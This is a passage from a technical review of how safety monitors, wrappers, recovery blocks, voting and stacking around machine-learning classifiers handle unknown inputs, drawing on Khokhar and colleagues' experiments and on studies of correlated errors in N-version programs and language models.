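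Researchers have proposed many better measures of confidence, but Khokhar and colleagues point out that most tests of these measures used data from the same distribution as the training data. Such tests cannot show whether a measure becomes overconfident on unknown inputs. They call this an open problem with suggestions but no best practices.

### The input processor

An input processor avoids the problem by examining the input directly. There are four main ways to build one.

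A distance check compares the input with the training examples. One version computes the average Euclidean distance to the k nearest examples and rejects the input if that average exceeds a limit. Setting the limit so that 99 percent of a separate set of known inputs pass gives a φ_k of about 0.01. If no training value exceeded 1,000, an input with the value 10,000 is at least 9,000 from every training example and fails the check. The result depends on the units, so designers normally rescale the features first. Otherwise, if one feature is a size in bytes and another a duration in seconds, differences of thousands of bytes will outweigh differences of a few seconds.

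Density checks estimate how probable the input is, P(X), and reject it if the estimate is too low. For naive Bayes, the check would use the density of 10⁻⁷⁵ before the division removes it. A cruder version checks whether each feature lies within its usual range. It misses strange combinations of ordinary values, such as a very long connection that transfers very little data, if long connections and small transfers are each common.

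Reconstruction checks use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Because the autoencoder learns only from the training data, it should reconstruct familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The check rejects an input that differs too much from its reconstruction. The check fails if the autoencoder has learned to compress so generally that it reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well too.

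The fourth kind of check uses a second classifier. This classifier may learn to tell known inputs from unknown ones, which requires examples of both, so someone has to collect or generate unknown inputs. Or it may learn the same labels as the main classifier, and the check rejects an input if the second classifier is unsure.

All four input checks have the same weakness. They work independently of the main classifier, so each rejects the same inputs whichever classifier it protects. On the network data, one check rejected 222 of every 1,000 inputs. The random forest had mislabelled 98 of these, but naive Bayes had mislabelled only about 16. For naive Bayes, the check therefore discarded about 206 right answers to prevent about 16 wrong ones, and it missed another 253 errors. Khokhar and colleagues note that an input check should ideally reject a damaged input only if the classifier cannot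 handle the damage.

### What the input checkers in the experiment had learned

The 2025 experiment used checks of the fourth kind. For tabular data, the second classifier was either Extra Trees, a forest that draws its candidate split points at random, or Linear Discriminant Analysis (LDA), which separates classes with straight boundaries. For images, it was one of two neural networks, ResNet50 or GoogLeNet. These classifiers normally learn from labelled examples. If a checker learned to recognise "unknown" inputs from examples of the withheld attacks, its φ_u shows only that it can recognise attacks it was trained on.

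The article does not specify which labels the checkers learned or how their output leads to a rejection. It states that the withheld classes occur only in the test set, which would mean that no component could have learned from them, but this statement is about what is unknown to the main classifier and does not mention the checkers.

The Extra Trees check rejected 22.2 percent of the network data around each of the five main classifiers, although their error rates ranged from 12 to 27 percent. The check therefore did not reject inputs whenever the second classifier disagreed with the main one, because the rejection rate would then have depended on the main classifier.

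One of the two remaining possibilities is that the checkers learned to separate known inputs from unknown ones. This would explain why nearly everything that the Extra Trees check rejected on the metro and software data was unknown. On the software data, a check that had not been trained on the withheld errors would have had to accept the six known kinds of error and reject the three withheld kinds, with almost no false alarms.

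Alternatively, the checkers may have learned the same two labels as the main classifier and rejected predictions when their confidence was low. This could happen even though the random forest was very confident in its wrong labels and Extra Trees is a close relative, because the two behave differently in the gaps between classes. Suppose a pressure reading is at most 10 in normal records and at least 20 in air leaks, and an oil leak gives a reading of 14. An ordinary tree places its split near 15, the middle of the gap, so nearly all the trees in a random forest label the oil leak as normal. Extra Trees scatters its splits across the gap, so about 60 percent of its trees would label the oil leak "normal" and 40 percent "failure", and a threshold of 0.8 would reject the prediction. If the check worked this way, its success is real but limited to unknown inputs that lie between known classes.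 For an input far outside the range of the training data, Extra Trees would be as confident as any other forest.

The evidence is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. The φ_u of the tabular input checks, and of every combination that contains one, is best treated as an upper estimate of how they would react to unknown inputs until someone retrains the checkers on data shown to exclude the withheld classes.

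The image results have a different problem. The ResNet50 check around DenseNet121, another neural network, rejected on average 3.2 percent of the inputs in the three image datasets. One fifth of each test set was unknown, so the bound φ_u ≤ φ/π limits the average φ_u to at most 0.16. But in the separate test on unknown images, this check had a φ_u of at least 0.83 on every dataset. Either the inputs or the settings must have differed between the two tests, and the article does not explain how.

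### The safety wrapper

Some safety wrappers use the classifier's internal workings, such as which neurons are active or the length of an input's path through a decision tree. Others treat the classifier as a black box and use only its inputs and outputs. The wrapper in the 2025 experiment was an input processor and an output processor joined by "or".

The rejection rate of such a wrapper follows almost entirely from those of its parts. Let a be the share of unknown inputs that the input check rejects, b the share that the output check rejects, and o the share that both reject. Adding a and b counts the overlap twice, so

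φ_u = a + b − o.

The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two rates. At that extreme one check adds nothing to the other, and φ_u equals the larger rate. Nor can the overlap be negative, so φ_u cannot exceed the sum of the rates, and it cannot exceed 1 either. Therefore

max(a, b) ≤ φ_u ≤ min(1, a + b).

If the checks were statistically independent, φ_u would be 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which lies between these limits. A wrapper's φ_u can be zero only if both of its checks have a φ_u of zero.

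The same limits apply to any other group of inputs, including a whole test set. The next table shows rejections per 1,000 test inputs, with Extra Trees as the input check.

| Data and main classifier | Input check alone | Output check alone | Limits for the wrapper | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, random forest | 222 | 1 | 222–223 | 223 |
| Network, logistic regression | 222 | 621 | 621–843 | 723 |
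| Metro, naive Bayes | 126 | 50 | 126–176 | 154 |
| Software, naive Bayes | 66 | 58 | 66–124 | 122 |

In the last row the wrapper nearly reaches its upper limit, so the two checks rejected almost entirely different inputs. They also caught different errors, since the input check caught 43 per 1,000, the output check 25, and the wrapper 68, the sum of the two. This is the best case for a wrapper. With logistic regression on the network data, adding the input check to the output check produced 102 more rejections per 1,000 but caught only about 2 more errors.

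Only the image results allow a test of the limits for unknown inputs alone, and they fall within the limits. On altered photographs of food, φ_u was 0.86 for the input check, 0.26 for the output check and 0.89 for the wrapper. The published results for tabular data do not allow this test because the wrapper around the random forest contained LDA, while the separate input check was Extra Trees. The wrapper rejected a smaller share of the unknown network attacks than the input check did (0.78 against 0.83), but this difference does not show that wrapping a classifier can lower φ_u.

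A wrapper does raise φ_k, within the same kind of limits. For example, an input check might have φ_u = 0.80 and φ_k = 0.01, while an output check rejects 5 percent of known inputs and no unknown ones. If the two checks never reject the same known input, the wrapper has φ_u = 0.80 and φ_k = 0.06. The ratio of the two rates falls from 80 to about 13, so a rejection by the wrapper is much weaker evidence that an input is unknown than a rejection by the input check alone. The wrapper may still be worth having, because the additional rejections may fall on ambiguous inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

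Requiring both checks to fail before rejecting an input could reduce false alarms, but it would be a poor choice here because the wrapper's φ_u would be at most the smaller of a and b. If the output check never rejects unknown inputs, the wrapper would never reject them either.

### SPROUT and its learned judge

A wrapper joined by "or" gives every check a veto. An alternative is to collect many measures of uncertainty and let another classifier learn when to reject. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, test a monitor of this kind called SPROUT. It draws on nine types of measure:

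- The probability left over after subtracting the highest class probability from 1.
- The entropy of the class probabilities.
- The share of features that lie outside their usual range.
- The entropy of a separate naive Bayes classifier.
- Agreement with one other classifier, combined with how certain that classifier is.
- The average of this agreement over several other classifiers.
- Agreement with many copies of a simple classifier, each trained on a different part of the data.
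- The share of the nearest training examples that the main classifier labels in the same way as the new input.
- The reconstruction error of an autoencoder.

The judge receives only these numbers, not the original input, so a judge trained on some datasets can work on another with completely different features. The measures, such as the autoencoder, still need training on the new dataset.

To train the judge for tabular data, Khokhar and colleagues ran nine classifiers on 26 datasets, including network attacks, forged biometric readings and failing hard disks. For each prediction they recorded the measures and whether the label was wrong. This produced more than 13 million examples, on which they trained a random forest of 30 trees to predict errors. They tested it on five datasets not used in training, and repeated the procedure with five different divisions of the datasets. They built a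 second judge for unsupervised classifiers, which learn without labels, and a third for images, which they trained on three image datasets at a time and tested on the fourth.

The best result came from logistic regression on SDN20, a dataset of network attacks, where the classifier mislabelled 22.63 percent of the inputs. SPROUT rejected all of those inputs and almost no others, for a rejection rate of 22.64 percent. For AlexNet, a neural network, it cut the error on photographs of food from 16.7 to 3.3 percent. SPROUT also caught almost all the errors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but reduced the errors only slightly on flowers and facial expressions. For unsupervised classifiers it at least halved the error.

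A monitor can reject a reasonable number of predictions and still choose them poorly. When TabNet, a neural network for tables, classified the network dataset UNSW-NB15, SPROUT rejected about as many predictions as TabNet had got wrong, but many errors remained. When the rejection rate φ equals the error rate ε, the rate of unnecessary rejections φ_c must equal the rate of missed errors ε_w, so SPROUT rejected about one correct prediction for every error it missed. With the monitors, classification also takes about four times as long for supervised tabular classifiers and about five times as long for the other two groups.

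None of this measures φ_u, because the benchmark does not report a separate test on unknown inputs. A test dataset was new to the judge, but the main classifier had learned from one part of it before labelling another, and the experimenters did not withhold any classes. A judge that works on an unfamiliar dataset can recognise familiar kinds of error there, but this does not show that it can recognise an unfamiliar kind of input.

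How the judges use the measures gives some reason for doubt. Khokhar and colleagues report how much each measure contributes to each judge's decisions, shown below with the measures grouped by what they use.

| Source of the measure | Supervised, tabular | Unsupervised, tabular | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other classifiers | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| The classifier's own probabilities | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
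| The input alone (feature ranges, reconstruction) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Separate naive Bayes classifier | 0.01 | not used | not used |
| Labels of the nearest neighbours | less than 0.01 | 0.03 | not used |

The measures that examine only the input are the most likely to react to something new, but they contribute little. They may still be useful, because the judges were trained on errors on known kinds of input. Novelty explains few of those errors, so the judges would have learned to give such measures little weight. One of the measures may also be badly set, because it defines a feature's usual range as within 0.9 standard deviations of its mean. If the feature follows a bell curve, about 37 percent of ordinary values fall outside that range.

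Checking the labels of the nearest neighbours would not help much either, because this check ignores how far away the neighbours are. Even when an input is far beyond all the training data, its 19 nearest examples may all have the same label, which counts as complete agreement.

The remaining check is agreement between classifiers, which accounts for most of the supervised judge's decisions. It works if different classifiers make different mistakes. But classifiers trained on the same data lack the same classes, and they may all mislabel inputs from those classes in the same way. In the 2025 metro data, the decision tree, the random forest, XGBoost and logistic regression each labelled roughly 99 percent of the oil leak records as normal, so a monitor that relied on their agreement would have accepted the wrong label.

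## How recovery blocks, voting and stacking pass on or lose rejections

Recovery blocks, voting and stacking each combine several classifiers, called members, most of which have their own checks. When a member rejects an unknown input, the combination may pass the rejection on to the surrounding system or replace it with a label. The decision rule determines which happens, and some rules lose every rejection, however good the members' checks are.

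### Recovery blocks

A recovery block works through its members in a fixed order:

1. Run the first member on the input.
2. If it gives a label, output that label and stop.
3. If it rejects, run the next member.
4. If the last member rejects too, reject the input.

Khokhar and colleagues advise starting a recovery block with members that let few wrong labels through, even if they reject a lot, and ending with members that rarely reject. If the first member rarely rejects, the later ones hardly ever run, so the block behaves almost like its first member alone.

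The block rejects an input only if every member does. Let rᵢ be the share of unknown inputs that member i rejects. Then

φ_u ≤ min(r₁, …, rₙ),

so adding a member can lower φ_u but never raise it. There is also a lower limit. Member i accepts a share 1 − rᵢ of the unknown inputs, and the block cannot accept more than the sum of these shares. Therefore

φ_u ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − rᵢ),

as long as the right-hand side is positive. If four members each reject 80 percent of the unknown inputs, the block rejects between 20 and 80 percent of them, and 41 percent (0.8⁴) if the rejections are independent. A single member that never rejects makes φ_u exactly zero. Its position does not matter for this, although it does affect which label the block outputs.

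Khokhar and colleagues built two blocks for tabular data, RB1 and RB2. RB2 has RB1's four members plus a fifth at the end. The last column gives the share of all test inputs that each member rejects, averaged over the three tabular datasets.

| Position | Classifier | Checks | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistic regression | Extra Trees, confidence | 0.352 |
| 2 | XGBoost | LDA, confidence | 0.169 |
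| 3 | Random forest | LDA | 0.159 |
| 4 | Decision tree | Extra Trees | 0.138 |
| 5 (RB2 only) | Decision tree | Confidence | 0.000 |

The fifth member, a decision tree, never rejects because it gives every label a probability of 1. RB2 therefore has φ_u = 0 by construction. Khokhar and colleagues added the tree to remove the block's rejections and maximise its accuracy.

RB1 rejects an input exactly when both of its input checks, Extra Trees and LDA, reject it. Its four members contain only these two checks. The random forest rejects exactly when LDA does, and the decision tree exactly when Extra Trees does. If both checks reject, the two wrappers at the front must also reject, since each contains one of the checks. This reasoning assumes that a check gives the same result in every member that contains it, which fits the equal rejection rates of the input checks around different classifiers.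 Logistic regression and XGBoost affect which label RB1 outputs, but not whether it outputs one. Both checks reject 11 percent of the test inputs on average, so RB1 does too.

RB2 outputs the decision tree's label for those 11 percent. This makes its fourth member redundant, because the fourth member outputs the tree's label if the Extra Trees check accepts an input, and the fifth member outputs the same label if the check rejects it. On the metro data, the tree labelled nearly all the oil leaks as normal, so the fifth member mostly turns rejections of oil leaks into wrong labels.

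The blocks for images contain a similar redundancy. RB1 tries five members in this order:

- AlexNet in a wrapper with GoogLeNet as the input check
- VGG11 in a wrapper with ResNet50
- DenseNet121 with a confidence check
- InceptionV3 in a wrapper with GoogLeNet
- InceptionV3 with a confidence check

The InceptionV3 wrapper has no effect, because when only its GoogLeNet check rejects an image, the next member outputs InceptionV3's label anyway. In general, a strict check achieves nothing if the block then runs the same classifier with a weaker version of that check.

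RB2 for images adds DenseNet121, with ResNet50 as its input check. This member rejects only 3.2 percent of the test images. About 1 percent of the images are rejected by both this member and the InceptionV3 confidence check, so the block can reject at most about 1 percent. Unlike its tabular counterpart, the block can still reject inputs, so the design alone does not fix its φ_u at zero.

### Voting

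A k-out-of-n vote runs all its members in parallel:

1. Run all n members on the input.
2. Count the votes for each label. A member that rejects votes for none.
3. If a label has at least k votes, output it.
4. Otherwise, reject the input.

A vote can reject an input that every member accepts, because the members may disagree. How often this happens depends on the number of labels. Suppose three members choose independently and uniformly among ten classes, and two votes are enough. The second member differs from the first with a probability of 0.9, and the third differs from both with a probability of 0.8. The vote then finds no agreement with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it rejects 72 percent of such inputs. For m classes the probability is

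(1 − 1/m)(1 − 2/m),

which is 0.69 for nine flower species, 0.61 for seven facial expressions and 0 for two labels.

Real classifiers seldom guess so evenly. If all three members copy a single vote on 80 percent of the inputs and choose independently on the rest, the rejection rate falls to 0.2 × 0.72, or 14.4 percent. The rate can also fall without copying. Suppose the tenth flower species looks like a tulip, one of the nine known species, and each member independently answers "tulip" with a probability of 0.8 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other eight. The vote then rejects only 8.9 percent of the photographs, because the members' answers, although independent given the photograph, all tend towards the same wrong label.

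If three members all choose between two labels, at least two of them must agree. Likewise, any odd number of members that all answer must produce a simple majority for one label. If a simple majority is enough, φ_u is therefore zero, even if the members guess at random. It can be above zero only if the rule requires more than a simple majority or the members themselves may reject. For five members, two labels and k = 3, the members' rejections have the following effect.

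| Members that reject | Members that answer | The vote rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | never |
| 1 | 4 | if they split 2–2 |
| 2 | 3 | unless all three agree |
| 3 or more | 2 or fewer | always |

In general, the vote must reject if n − k + 1 members reject. Here that means three of the five members, whereas a recovery block would reject only if all five did.

This comparison applies to the tabular experiment because Khokhar and colleagues used the same five members for the vote as for RB2. When both input checks reject an input, four members reject it and only the unchecked tree still votes, so any rule that requires at least two votes rejects the input. The vote therefore rejects everything that RB1 rejects, while RB2 rejects nothing.

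When only one input check rejects, the outcome depends on k and the remaining members. If only Extra Trees rejects, the random forest, XGBoost and the unchecked tree can still vote. With k = 3 all of them must agree, and they often will, because all three are based on decision trees. If only LDA rejects, the remaining votes come from logistic regression and two copies of the same tree, so logistic regression has to be confident and agree with the tree. Khokhar and colleagues do not state k for these five members or for the three in their image vote, which are DenseNet121 with ResNet50 as its input check, InceptionV3 with a confidence check, and the AlexNet wrapper.

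Combining scores instead of labels can remove rejections altogether. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) combined pairs of neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. In one arrangement, the pair gave a label only if both networks agreed on it, and otherwise gave "undecided". With two convolutional networks, a common design for images, 99.33 percent of the outputs were right, 0.21 percent were wrong and 0.46 percent were undecided. When they instead added the networks' scores and chose the label with the highest total, 99.63 percent were right, but the share of wrong labels also rose, to 0.37 percent. No output was undecided, because there is always a highest total.

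### Weighted voting

In a weighted vote, each member i has a weight wᵢ. A label passes if the weights of the members that gave it total at least a threshold T. If every weight is 1 and T = k, this is an ordinary vote in which at least k members must agree.

Unequal weights can leave the decision to a single member. With weights of 5, 2 and 2 and T = 5, the heaviest member's label always passes. If that member rejects, the other two have a combined weight of only 4, so the vote rejects too. The vote's φ_u therefore equals that of the heaviest member. If this member never rejects, the vote's φ_u is zero even when both others reject every unknown input.

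How a vote counts rejecting members also matters. If a label needs more than half of the total weight, a rejection counts against every label. If it needs more than half of the weight of the members that answered, a rejecting member drops out and the others decide. With two labels, a vote under the second rule rejects only when all members reject or the labels tie exactly, so it loses rejections almost as readily as a recovery block.

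Khokhar and colleagues set each weight to 1 − ε_w, where ε_w is the member's residual error. Rejections do not reduce this weight, so a member that rejected everything would get the highest possible weight. The wrapper around logistic regression labels only 62 percent of the inputs correctly but has a weight of 0.971, while the unchecked tree labels 90 percent correctly and has a weight of 0.896.

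In practice the weights differ too little to matter much. Calculated from the average error rates, the five weights are 0.896, 0.971, 0.973, 0.974 and 0.984, which add up to 4.798. Any three of them add up to more than half of this total, and no two do. A weighted vote with a threshold of one half would therefore give the same output as an unweighted vote with k = 3 on every input. The weights matter only near certain other thresholds. With T = 2.9, for example, a label needs three votes if the unchecked tree is not among them, and four if it is. The experiment gave different rejection rates for the weighted and unweighted votes, so at least one of them must not have used a simple majority. Khokhar and colleagues do not state the threshold, and they mention weights for "three" classifiers although the tabular vote has five.

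Weights can also change from input to input, for instance if each member's weight is its confidence in its current prediction. This is a poor choice for unknown inputs, because it gives the most influence to classifiers that are overconfident far from their training data. A fully grown decision tree, for example, would always have the maximum weight.

### Stacking

A stack replaces the fixed rule with a second-level classifier:

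1. Run all n members on the input.
2. Collect the output and the trust score of each member, 2n numbers in all.
3. Feed these numbers to the second-level classifier.
4. Output its label.

If the stack can output only class labels, it cannot reject, so its φ_u is zero even if every member rejects every unknown input. A designer can avoid this by giving the second level a "reject" output or a check of its own. The image stack did reject some unknown inputs, so its second level must have been able to reject. For the tabular stack, Khokhar and colleagues used a random forest as the second level, with the same five members as in the vote. They had also tried logistic regression, naive Bayes and LDA as the second level, with very unsatisfactory results.

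A lost rejection can still be useful, because the second-level classifier can learn which label usually goes with the members' rejections. Suppose the members reject 50 of its 1,000 training records of network traffic, and 40 of those 50 are attacks. The classifier learns to output "anomaly" for this pattern of rejections. If a new kind of attack, absent from the training data, later triggers the same pattern, the stack correctly labels it as an anomaly. The attack then counts towards α_u instead of φ_u. On the metro data, stacking reached nearly perfect accuracy in this way.

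This works because "anomaly" covers everything that is not normal, including attacks nobody has seen before. It also depends on which known inputs the members reject. If 40 of the 50 rejected records were harmless but unusual, such as nightly backups, the second-level classifier would learn to label rejected inputs "normal", and it would mislabel the new attack the same way. φ_u is zero in both cases, but α_u could be 1 in one and 0 in the other. Even if the classifier learns to label rejected inputs "anomaly", a harmless input of a new kind will get that label too and cause a false alarm. The classifier also needs enough rejections of known inputs to learn from, and a check with very few false alarms produces few of them.

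With many classes, no label means "something else". If the members reject a photograph of a tenth flower species, the second-level classifier still has to name one of the nine known species. At best, it names the species that was most common among training photographs with the same pattern of outputs. This is always wrong for the tenth species, but it may be right for a rotated photograph of a known species, especially if the members pass on their preferred labels along with their rejections. A rejection alone does not indicate which species to choose, so Khokhar and colleagues limit this benefit of stacking to tasks with two labels.

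This kind of stack has another limitation, which a "reject" output would not fix. Its second level receives only the members' outputs and trust scores, not the input. If all the members confidently label a new attack as normal, with the same scores they give ordinary traffic, the second-level classifier has to treat both the same way.

### Measuring how much members differ

All of these combinations need members that do not fail together. Khokhar and colleagues chose members with the help of three measures, each a share of the test inputs:

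- Disagreement is the share on which two classifiers give different outputs.
- Double fault is the share that both classifiers mislabel. For a larger set, it is the share that all of them mislabel.
- Double reject is the share that both classifiers reject or, for a larger set, that all of them reject.

They recommend high disagreement, low double fault and low double reject. The last recommendation is questionable for unknown inputs. A recovery block rejects exactly the inputs that all its members reject, so the double reject of the whole set is the block's rejection rate. On unknown inputs alone, this rate is φ_u. Choosing members with a low double reject is sensible for known inputs, because the block can then usually find an answer, but it also produces a block that rarely rejects unknown inputs. A designer would do better to measure double reject separately on the two groups and look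 for a low value on known inputs and a high one on unknown inputs.

In a task with two labels, a double fault on an unknown input means that two members give the same wrong label, because there is only one. If all the members mislabel the input, recovery blocks and votes pass on the wrong label, whatever their order, weights or thresholds, though a stack could in principle still correct it. With more than two classes, members can give different wrong labels, and a vote may detect the disagreement.

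*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this with correlated wrong-answer agreement, which is the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. At a value of 1, comparing the two models would reveal none of their errors, and at 0 it would reveal all of them.

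The published disagreement figures should be read with some caution. Khokhar and colleagues treat a rejection as one more class when they compare classifiers. The tree with the Extra Trees check rejects 13.8 percent of the inputs and the unchecked tree rejects none, so the two must disagree on at least 13.8 percent of inputs. The published value is 0.05, which suggests that the calculation did not count rejection as a class.

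The choice of members also seems inconsistent. Khokhar and colleagues left logistic regression with a confidence check out of the vote because it disagreed with the wrapper around logistic regression on only 3 percent of inputs. But they kept both the random forest with LDA and the XGBoost wrapper with LDA, which disagreed with each other on only 1 percent, so the vote almost counts one member twice.

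### Why separately built versions fail together

The hope that several versions of a program will fail on different inputs predates its use in machine learning. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. If the programs fail independently, each with probability p, all N fail together with probability pᴺ. Three programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs would then all fail together once in a billion runs.

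Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this assumption. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. The experimenters then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

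Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 percent of the inputs. But the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. If every version had failed independently on 1 percent of the inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, the expected number of such inputs would be only about 0.0002 in a million.

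Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes in the difficult parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions, even when they work separately. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. But their count of joint failures somewhat overstates how often voting would fail, because a version failed a test if any of 241 results was wrong. Two versions that failed together may have given different wrong outputs, and a voter could have detected some of these cases.

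Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli argue more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. For example, if two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in 100 million runs. Confirming a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million runs without a joint failure.

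Doran and Reif's digit recognisers show the same problem in classifiers. The next table gives percentages of 10,000 test images, and its last column gives the correlated wrong-answer agreement calculated from them.

| Pair of networks | Wrong alone | Same wrong label | Undecided | Wrong-answer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected | 1.60 and 1.51 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Two convolutional | 0.42 and 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
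| One of each | 1.60 and 0.42 | 0.19 | 1.58 | 0.11 |

The two fully connected networks differ only in the precision of their internal values, and they agree on a wrong digit for 1.12 percent of the images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.02 percent, and not always with the same digit. Two networks with different designs agree on a wrong label much less often, but still far more often than if their errors were independent. All the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment measures shared errors on known kinds of input.

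### Shared errors among language models

N-version programming was once used mostly in safety-critical systems because it was expensive. Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with the method again. Recent comparisons of language models suggest that their errors overlap considerably.

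*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, the models agreed substantially more often than the third of the time expected if they had picked among those options at random. Two related Llama models, one of which also handles images, gave the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions they both missed. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to agree more, but so did more accurate models in general. Replacing weak members of a vote with better ones may therefore make the remaining errors harder to detect.

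In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Weak models alone would hardly explain the vote's lower accuracy, since 15 independent models that were each right only 70 percent of the time would produce a correct majority on about 95 percent of the questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote cannot identify which one.

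All the models in a set can share a fault. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems to four language models. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them (5.7 percent), so even a vote that required unanimity would have passed it on. If the models had equal error rates and erred independently, each would have to be wrong 49 percent of the time to produce this result, about as often as random guessing.

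*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models also share errors when they make rough estimates of quantities. On one dataset, combining 15 models would have reduced their bias by a factor of 3.87 if their errors had been independent, but the actual factor was 1.00, meaning no reduction. Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, since they make every model look wrong in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the items as possibly having wrong answers, but removing them changed the average error per item by only 5.3 percent. Unlike in the multiple-choice results, models of the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others.

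*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the errors are equally large, averaging three such forecasts is about as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The correlation overstates how far the models share misconceptions, because chance in the outcomes also correlates their errors. If an event with a true probability of 60 percent does not happen, every well-informed forecaster errs in the same direction.

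None of these studies tested whether a combination rejects unknown inputs. They do show that different developers and designs do not guarantee different errors, even on ordinary questions. On unknown inputs, even independent errors may not help. Four classifiers each labelled roughly 99 percent of the metro system's oil leaks as normal, so all four must have been wrong together on at least about 96 percent of them, whatever the correlation between their errors. This can happen even when the classifiers have a low double fault on known inputs.

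## What the tests on unknown inputs found

Khokhar and colleagues ran eight fail-controlled classifiers on test sets that contained only unknown inputs, so the share of inputs rejected in each test is φ_u, which ranged from 0 to 1. An input check around a random forest rejected every oil leak in the metro data, while the longer recovery block (RB2) and the stack rejected practically no unknown records in any of the three tabular datasets. Most of these differences depend on whether a design contains a good input check and passes on that check's rejections.

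### The unknown inputs

The experimenters used half of each dataset for training, 20 percent for validation and 30 percent for testing.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Unknown inputs | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18 | Network attacks | 2 | Password guessing against SSH and FTP, infiltration | 20% |
| ARANCINO | Software errors | 2 | Errors in three services: NodeRed, Redis and Arancino-manager | 8% |
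| MetroPT | Metro failures | 2 | Oil leaks | 12% |
| FER2013 | Facial expressions | 7 | Altered photographs | 20% |
| Flower | Flower species | 9 | Altered photographs | 20% |
| Food-101 | Dishes | 10 | Altered photographs | 20% |

The tabular datasets contain hundreds of thousands of records each, so every tabular rate is computed from thousands of unknown records, but these come from at most three unknown classes. Each rate also combines those classes, so it doesn't show any differences between them. If the three withheld network attacks contributed equally many records, a φ_u of 0.83 could mean 0.83 for each attack, or 1.00 for both kinds of password guessing and 0.49 for infiltration.

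For the first batch of unknown images, the experimenters applied four kinds of alteration:

- a rotation by 90 degrees to the left
- a change of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue
- random noise with a standard deviation of 25
- changes made by a generative adversarial network, a neural network that learns to produce realistic images

The second batch was made with the fast gradient sign method, which shifted each pixel value by 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 51 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, or about twice the standard deviation of the random noise. Most people would notice such a change at once. A check that detects it may still miss the fainter changes a careful attacker would choose.

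None of the six tests covers the case of the tenth flower species, where a classifier has many specific labels and the input fits none of them. The altered photographs still show known classes, and the tabular classifiers have only two labels.

### Rejection rates of the eight designs

The next table gives values of φ_u. In its first three rows, the main classifier is the random forest for the tabular tests and DenseNet121 for the image tests. The random forest's input check is Extra Trees when used alone, but the wrapper contains Linear Discriminant Analysis (LDA) instead. DenseNet121's input check is ResNet50, both alone and in the wrapper.

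| Design | CICIDS18 | ARANCINO | MetroPT | FER2013 | Flower | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Output check | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Safety wrapper | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Recovery block RB1 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Recovery block RB2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
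| Voting | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Weighted voting | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Stacking | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

In their summary, Khokhar and colleagues say that the input check, the wrapper, weighted voting and, to a lesser extent, RB1 tend to reject unknown inputs, while RB2 and stacking are very unlikely to. This matches the results on tabular data but not on images. RB2 rejected 82 percent of the altered faces in FER2013, and stacking rejected 90 percent. Stacking also rejected more altered photographs than RB1 did on all three image datasets.

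The summary does not mention the output check's rates on tabular data, which are 0.00, 0.04 and 0.00. This check, the simplest one around a single classifier, did almost as badly as the combinations that let unknown inputs through. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that the problem was limited to certain combinations of several classifiers. Plain voting also deserves more attention than the summary gives it, which is only a mention of its perfect score on the metro data. No design did better on the tabular data, but on Flower and Food-101 plain voting accepted most of the altered photographs.

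### How many known records the checks rejected

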